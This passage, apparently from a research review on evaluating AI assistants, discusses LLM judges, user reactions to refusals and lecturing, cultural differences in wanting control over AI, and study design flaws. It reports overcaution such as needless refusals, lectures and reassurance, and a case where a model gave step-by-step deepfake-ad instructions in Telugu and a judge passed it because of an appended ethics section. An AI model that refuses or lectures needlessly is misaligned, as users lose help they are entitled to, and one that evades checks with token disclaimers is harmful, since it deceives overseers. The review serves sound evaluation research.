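Some newer models also favour ethical refusals more than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with human choices on 27,734 pairs of replies. Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request, instead of refusing it on ethical grounds, helped a reply's chances about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. The study used different data and a different statistic from Pasch, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Both sets of judges are also older than today's models.

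The newer judges also favoured replies that discussed emotions and empathy over replies about challenge and personal growth, more than people did. Such a judge might reward an assistant for consoling the fasting woman when she only wanted menus. Models and people agreed on about 70% of the general comparisons, but GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of comparisons about academic and legal advice, below the 50% expected by chance. Comments may also gain Reddit votes by being early or funny, not only by giving good advice.

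#### What models can label

Models label what a reply does more dependably than they guess how a user feels about it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model's ratings of flattery and agreement tracked those of human raters well. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that three model judges agreed almost perfectly on which replies were refusals, and substantially on which contained disclaimers. But they could not agree on which replies had quietly sanitised the material, so the researchers dropped that measure. An evaluator who relies on such labels would catch open refusals but miss replies that sanitise the material without saying so.

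Some evidence suggests that models can judge satisfaction too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two model judges agreed with human raters 59% of the time on which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying, while the raters agreed with each other only 47% of the time. But the raters were also guessing what someone else would feel, so the result shows only that a model can replace outside raters, not the users themselves.

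A reasonable compromise is to use a model to sort all the transcripts and to ask the users about a random sample. If the model's sorting and the users' answers differ on a particular kind of reply, the evaluator should trust the users about how those replies felt.

### Language and culture

Most of the experiments on refusals and corrections recruited people in the United States, and people elsewhere may want something different from an assistant. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about imagined future systems, such as one that manages a home.

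| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |

These results suggest that an assistant that acts unasked might bother Chinese users less. But control mattered to all three groups, and culture explained only about 5% of the variance in how much it mattered. The groups also differed in age, income and gender, and the researchers don't know whether stated preferences predict how people treat a real assistant.

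Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2015), in *Observing the restriction of another person*, asked 197 people in Salzburg to imagine that a company had refused them or a friend a job interview for no apparent reason. When the refusal affected the participants themselves, Arab immigrants and people of Austrian or German background reported nearly the same reactance (4.32 and 4.31 out of 5). When it affected a friend, the immigrants reported more than the other group (4.65 against 4.01). If this holds for assistants, a test that includes only people's own needs could miss a difference between cultural groups. An evaluator could add requests on behalf of someone else, such as a man asking what his fasting mother should eat.

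Translating the scales also causes problems. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, a study in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States, measured only anger, because coding thousands of written thoughts in several languages was too difficult. *Exploring college students’ resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* cites support from non-Western cultures for treating reactance as anger plus negative thoughts, but its items on negative thoughts include one about whether the school provided enough exercise facilities, which is closer to a complaint about services. Scores from such different items aren't comparable across countries.

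Automated judges may also be less reliable outside English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), two models refused an English request for help with a deceptive deepfake advertisement. When the request was in Telugu, one of them gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics at the end, and the judge accepted the reply because of that section.

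### Common faults

The most common weakness in this research is its reliance on imagined scenarios. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), which studied American workers' reactions to descriptions of unrequested AI help, acknowledges that stated intentions cannot establish whether feeling threatened stops people from adopting AI. With nothing at stake, participants may report less anger than real users would feel, and more of them may say they would stop using an assistant than actually would.

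Tests with a single exchange can't measure the effects of repetition, and longer sessions may reveal only a little more. After 18 questions in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, people who had received four refusals did not view refusals more negatively overall than those who had received two. The difference appeared only among people with a high need for definite answers. An overall average would hide this difference, which is a reason to measure such traits at the start.

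Paid raters are convenient, but because they have agreed to finish the task, they can't show how many people would have left the conversation after being lectured twice. Many are also experienced at taking surveys in English, and may be more patient with clumsy software than someone who needs an answer soon.

Novelty can skew results in either direction, because people may enjoy a new style for a few days and then tire of it, or resent an unfamiliar restriction and then get used to it. Comparing the first week with the second helps show which is happening, though two weeks may be too short.

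Public complaints are a good source of test cases, though they can't show how common a problem is. After the complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, an evaluator could ask every new version calm questions before release and check the answers for needless reassurance.
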